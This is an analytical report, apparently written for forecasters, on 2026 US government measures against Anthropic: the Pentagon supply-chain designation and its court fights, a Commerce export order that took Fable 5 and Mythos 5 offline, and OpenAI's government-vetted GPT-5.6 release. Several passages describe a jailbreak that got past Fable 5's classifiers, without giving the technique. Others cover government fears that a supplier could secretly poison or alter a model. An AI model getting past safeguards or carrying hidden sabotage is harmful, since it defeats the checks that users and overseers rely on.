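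The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies had started to cut off Claude on Trump's instruction.

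### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from the defence act for 2011, when Congress worried about tampering with imported technology. The section defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" could sabotage a national security system, plant malicious functions in it or otherwise undermine it. Such systems include those for intelligence, military command and weapons. The secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for these systems and for the technology that goes into them.

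Section 3252 does not apply to civilian agencies, and it does not let the secretary ban defence contractors from dealing with the supplier in their other business. Hegseth had ordered such a ban in a post on X, and government lawyers later conceded that it had no statutory basis. The secretary must also decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

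The other law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology in general, and it defines risk by what "any person" might do, without mentioning an adversary. It too governs only government purchasing, including what contractors use in their government work. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before being excluded, but officials can postpone this step for urgent national security reasons.

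A supplier has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can hear that challenge, but it generally can't be the first court to hear other federal claims. Anthropic filed both on 9 March. The San Francisco case concerned Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit case concerned only section 4713.

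The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked all three measures before her. It restored the status quo of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

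On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during the war with Iran (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling came thirteen days after the injunction and left Anthropic able to work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported.

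### Operational control and trust

The government argued that a military can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may be used for. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto". He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He based this partly on a December meeting where Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor.

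Lin's final judgment of 27 August rejected the sabotage theory mainly on the facts. The government did not dispute that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or read what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

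As the case went on, the government dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued that the company might poison a future version without anyone being able to reliably detect it. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers said the Pentagon has to be able to trust its AI supplier because models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it can't check them as it would check hardware. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that any AI supplier could poison a model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models.

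That left trust as the only ground specific to Anthropic. In the Washington case, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that doesn't trust a supplier can stop buying from it. Lin agreed. In her view, section 3252 was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. If mere distrust were enough, she wrote, the law's limits on the secretary would mean nothing.

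She also found procedural faults. The record contained no evidence that the Pentagon had considered any less intrusive measure. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is the government's best argument, since a commander may reasonably not want to argue about contract terms in a crisis. But it is mainly a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much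 weaker justification for a ban at the Treasury or an order to private companies to stop trading with Anthropic.

### Retaliation for speech

Anthropic argued that the sanctions violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising the government. A company making this claim has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action regardless of the speech.

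The government's lawyers responded that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the sanctions came only after he refused the contract terms. They argued that the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without making public statements.

Lin did not accept this. The two limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. The government had also told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which Lin took as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation.

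The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment, and also the Fifth because it gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand. The court called the broad measures "illegal and baseless". It ruled for the government on Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Some or all of the claims against several agencies also failed because those agencies had taken no action or only provisional steps.

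The evidence on motive is less clear than the evidence on sabotage. Hegseth made his threat in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract terms. This suggests the refusal itself mattered, although newspapers had been covering the quarrel for weeks. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit named the refusal as the impetus for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Amodei's refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement, so timing can't distinguish their effects.

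Either way, Anthropic's refusal triggered the sanctions, so a forecaster watching for dangerous capabilities or security failures would have had no warning. A forecaster following the Pentagon's contract policy would have had seven weeks' warning, from Hegseth's memo to the sanctions. Anyone who knew about the ultimatum would have had three days' warning and an exact deadline.

### The split between the courts

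In early September, a week after Lin's judgment, Michael posted on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin had no power over the section 4713 exclusion, which was still in force, so the post was consistent with the judgment even though it looked like defiance.

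The D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 Act and the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the opacity of AI models. Lin reasoned that opacity was no reason to single out Anthropic, since every such model is opaque. At the oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao had suggested that an unpredictable model and a supplier the government didn't trust were together reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The statutes' wording may explain part of the difference, because section 4713 did not require the government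 to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the Act requires. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

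The court had not decided on the request in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases are thin support for a forecast because they leave out the requests that the court turned down, and appeals courts turn down most such requests.

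At the start of December 2026, the section 3252 designation was unlawful and the section 4713 exclusion was in force. Axios had reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment. A forecast question on whether a court would strike down "the designation" by the end of September could reasonably have been resolved as either yes or no.

### Business after the rulings

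Lin's rulings restored Anthropic's right to compete for government work, but they could not force anyone to buy its models. Before the injunction, one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions. In May, Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Lin's injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to make that kind of purchasing choice.

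The designation's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would remove 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Anthropic was a party to the lawsuit, and the injunction blocked most of the measures its estimate assumed. The government argued that Anthropic's rapid growth between April and June showed the label had done little harm, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force throughout.

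The exclusion was not complete even inside the Pentagon. In April, as the D.C. Circuit left the label in place, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

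## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Pentagon's designation ended Anthropic's military contracts. Three months later, a letter from the Commerce Department took the company's two newest models offline for all users for 18 days. The letter gave no reason, so most of the evidence about the government's motives comes from officials, many of them anonymous, and from Anthropic itself.

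### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave 12 American technology and financial firms early access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software before hackers with similar tools could exploit them. On Tuesday 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 used the same underlying model but was open to the public, with stronger safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

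Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks on the financial system, and Jassy did so the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he also told Bessent he worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

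Amazon's warning is the best-documented trigger, but not the only one. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

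### How a rule about foreigners closed the models to everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also serve a foreign military. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and applies the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls come from published rules, so exporters know in advance what needs a licence, but no such rule covered Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

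An is-informed letter fills that gap at once. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft rule, invite comments, or get approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee in July that no such review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026).

Mayer Brown identifies two provisions behind Lutnick's letter. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter's licence requirement extended far beyond those services, covering exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according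 to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The deemed-export rule extended the order to foreign users inside the United States, roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving technology, a French student's use of it in Boston is an export to France. The rule had also applied to encryption software in the 1990s.

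Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It had no reliable way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users in real time, and disobeying the order risked criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

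### The talks and the return, 13 June to 1 July

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who advises President Trump, published the administration's version of events on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that the government would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. The signatories called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

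Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The talks had ended by Tuesday with the order still in force. Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France on Wednesday. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and set up a joint way of judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

Also on Thursday, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Trump softened his stance the next day, 19 June.

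The first concession came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the change. The letter did not cover Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

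Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, including those abroad, so an informal restriction had replaced the legal one. A forecast question that asked only whether "the models" would be back by 1 July would have had no clear answer.

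Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

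Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company had trained, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These commitments resemble the voluntary arrangements in an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June, but Anthropic made them while the government was still restricting its products.

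### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that export law might control: a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The case for controlling weights is strongest, because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected some employees but no ordinary customers.

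Outputs are harder to classify. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, which would make each answer a separate export. Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory well, because it named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

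The order therefore depends mainly on treating access as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, meaning that a foreign person learns something about the technology itself. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that merely having access to technology is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's computers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power.

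Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model can transfer some of its capabilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. If that risk of copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

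Lutnick cited a military-intelligence provision that applies to particular countries, yet the order also shut out users in Britain and Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement of this kind "without precedent". Lutnick also cited a provision on emerging technology, which may require consultation between agencies and public notice. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had done either.

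Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published source code as protected speech. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the supply-chain designation. But Rozenshtein made that judgement before the letter was public, and already doubted that remote use was an export.

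The government had few better options under existing law. Trump's Commerce Department had abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", and that exemption helped defeat the TikTok orders of 2020.

### Why a court challenge is hard

The order's legal authority was doubtful, but this did not protect Anthropic. The 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A plaintiff can still argue that officials went beyond the law altogether or violated the Constitution, but these claims are harder to win than a claim that the decision was poorly reasoned. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did two months earlier when it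 refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion.

The larger obstacle to a lawsuit was time. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a federal court. If it had sued over the Commerce letter on Monday 15 June and won just as quickly, the ruling would have come on 2 July, a day after Fable 5 returned. Each day offline also lost the company customers while it prepared to go public, and it would have had to sue the same department it was asking for help. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gave two reasons to doubt that the order would last, but both assumed that Anthropic would go to court, and it negotiated instead.

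Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had built its platform on Fable 5. The American company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later.

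Courts usually dismiss a request to stop an order that no longer exists. Legion can argue that its case should continue because Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back, but that is harder than challenging an order in force. The government similarly weakened the encryption cases of the 1990s by changing its rules before a final ruling. An agency can often keep a court from deciding whether an order was lawful by withdrawing the order.

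### A refused fix or a minor finding

According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic came forward with the jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and it issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

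Both sides say that officials demanded action before sending the letter and that the models stayed online until it arrived. It is much less clear what a fix would have meant, and neither side has published exactly what officials asked for. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on the blog thezvi that blocking one reported technique should be easy, but promising that nobody would ever find another is impossible. The new classifier took more than two weeks of work with the government. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, withdrawing the model was the only demand it could have met in time. But Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before telling the government, so Anthropic may have had longer than 90 minutes to respond.

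Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. After the shutdown, it tested other models and found that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could already get from other products what the jailbreak gave them.

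Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but she had received the report from Anthropic. The government has published no test results that contradict Anthropic's.

Kessler testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated highly the safeguards whose supposed weakness led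 to the order, though they may have reached that view only afterwards.

Anthropic's tests also don't address part of the administration's argument. They show that the results in Amazon's report were harmless, but Sacks was concerned that a guardrail failure could expose Mythos's full abilities to the public. A bypass that produces something trivial today may lead to a more serious one. There was some reason to worry. According to Mowshowitz, Fable's own documentation described a substantial jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which said it was making progress towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a whole range of harmful abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that the Amazon technique had only reached tasks that its classifiers blocked as an extra precaution.

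The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. Officials seem to have reacted mainly to somebody getting past the safeguards at all.

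### The suspicion of retaliation

Within hours of the shutdown, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the company that had defied the Pentagon. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That is a reasonable ground for restricting Mythos, but it does not explain an order over results that weaker models could match.

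Other evidence counts against retaliation as the main motive. The first warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which stood to lose money if the company suffered. The government lifted the order after 18 days but was still defending the Pentagon exclusion in court. On the day the government partly restored Mythos, OpenAI was limiting the release of its new models at the government's request, which a campaign against Anthropic alone would not explain.

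Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. No court has tested that denial, and no memo about this order has become public like the one in which a Pentagon official complained about Anthropic's "hostile manner". Even if hostility did not cause the order, it may have affected how officials carried it out. A company on better terms with the White House might have received more than an afternoon's notice. Lutnick addressed the first letter to Amodei, but the two that relaxed the controls went to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Spencer Fane infers that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations.

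### Earlier worries about Mythos and the NSA test

Some officials had wanted to restrict Mythos before the public could use Fable 5. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

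This history explains features of the order that the jailbreak does not. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, yet the letter also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. One of the letter's legal grounds was the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the government let American organisations have Mythos back first. Worry about who had access to Mythos was therefore probably an underlying cause. That worry had existed for weeks, though, and Amazon's warning on 11 June explains why Lutnick acted on 12 June.

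An NSA test of Mythos may have added to the alarm. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had stated in a private briefing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist published the remark on 14 June, and a week later it was spreading on social media as a claim that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, then explained that the quotation was accurate but lacked context. The test was an authorised exercise on the government's own networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

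A US official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them that quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The stronger claim therefore rests on Senator Warner's account of a private conversation. The test may also have involved an earlier version of Mythos, since Warner spoke only two days after Mythos 5 came out.

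Even the milder version would help explain why security officials feared Mythos in the wrong hands. But it doesn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, and there is no public evidence that the test led to Lutnick's letter. Warner mentioned it as a reason to test frontier models earlier before release, not as a criticism of Anthropic.

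## The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review of new models

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable AI models before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. By the end of June, however, the government was approving the first customers for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, one by one.

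### The cancelled signing in May

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI safety tests. His officials began to reconsider in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. By early May the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it.

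A leaked draft order along these lines gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release, if the developer agreed. Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May in front of the leaders of the big AI companies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

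David Sacks had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also helped persuade the White House, although Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the decision. OpenAI supported the order. A person familiar with the discussions explained the decision more simply in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

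Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had asked for the much stronger step of compulsory testing of advanced models. Trump's own coalition was divided, so a forecaster who knew only that the administration disliked regulation would have missed one side of the dispute.

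Trump signed a revised version on 2 June that cut the review window from 90 days to 30. Sacks called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The objection to the draft's longer window was fair, since companies had recently released six models in three months and 90-day reviews would have overlapped. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had the staff for overlapping reviews.

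John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government would do with a model it got 30 days early. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the vendor knows what to repair, but access to a model doesn't by itself reveal anything to fix. Under the order, chosen companies and agencies would use the model to find and patch holes in their own systems before its public release.

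### The classified test and the licensing clause

The review applies to a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify using a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Because the benchmark tests hacking ability, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that the benchmarks may never become public, in which case outsiders could not work out in advance which models the review covers.

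A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places the 30 days before the release to those partners. Press reports often described them as 30 days before public release, but the public may have to wait longer.

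Section 3(c) of the executive order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers kept control over when to release their models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, found no penalty for companies that stayed out, but warned that they might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless an existing or new statute authorised it.

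The clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore use its export-control powers against Anthropic on 12 June without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued under the clause.

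### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* first reported the administration's request.

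Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman wrote to employees that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and that OpenAI had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

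On 26 June OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the cheap and fast Luna, to only about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials made these decisions. The company sent a list and got feedback on it, as WIRED reported in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

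In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI used milder wording, writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders. OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the quickest route to a wide release.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below "Critical", the highest level of its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, its strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The government either used a lower threshold or was less sure of OpenAI's tests.

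CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would launch for everyone that Thursday. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a "green light" from the administration. According to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*, the model became generally available on 9 July. This was 13 days after the limited launch and close to Altman's estimate.

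### Whether a request can be a restriction

The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios. The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, that the June order bars compulsory licensing, and that any testing or meeting with government experts is voluntary.

This is right as a description of the law. No known order bound OpenAI, so it could have launched to everyone on 26 June without breaking any rule. Under the definitions used for the other cases, GPT-5.6 counts as a case of an informal request, like South Korea's to DeepSeek in 2025.

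The request still changed the release. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was holding a limited preview instead because the government had asked. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have refused. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's newest models offline, and he could have sent OpenAI a similar one within hours. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the letter implicitly threatened every later model.

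There is no public evidence that any official threatened OpenAI. The company had already been working with the White House on the release before the letter to Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment does not explain all of its cooperation. But letting officials go through a list of customers is a much bigger concession than showing them a model, and the letter to Anthropic is the most likely reason OpenAI agreed to it.

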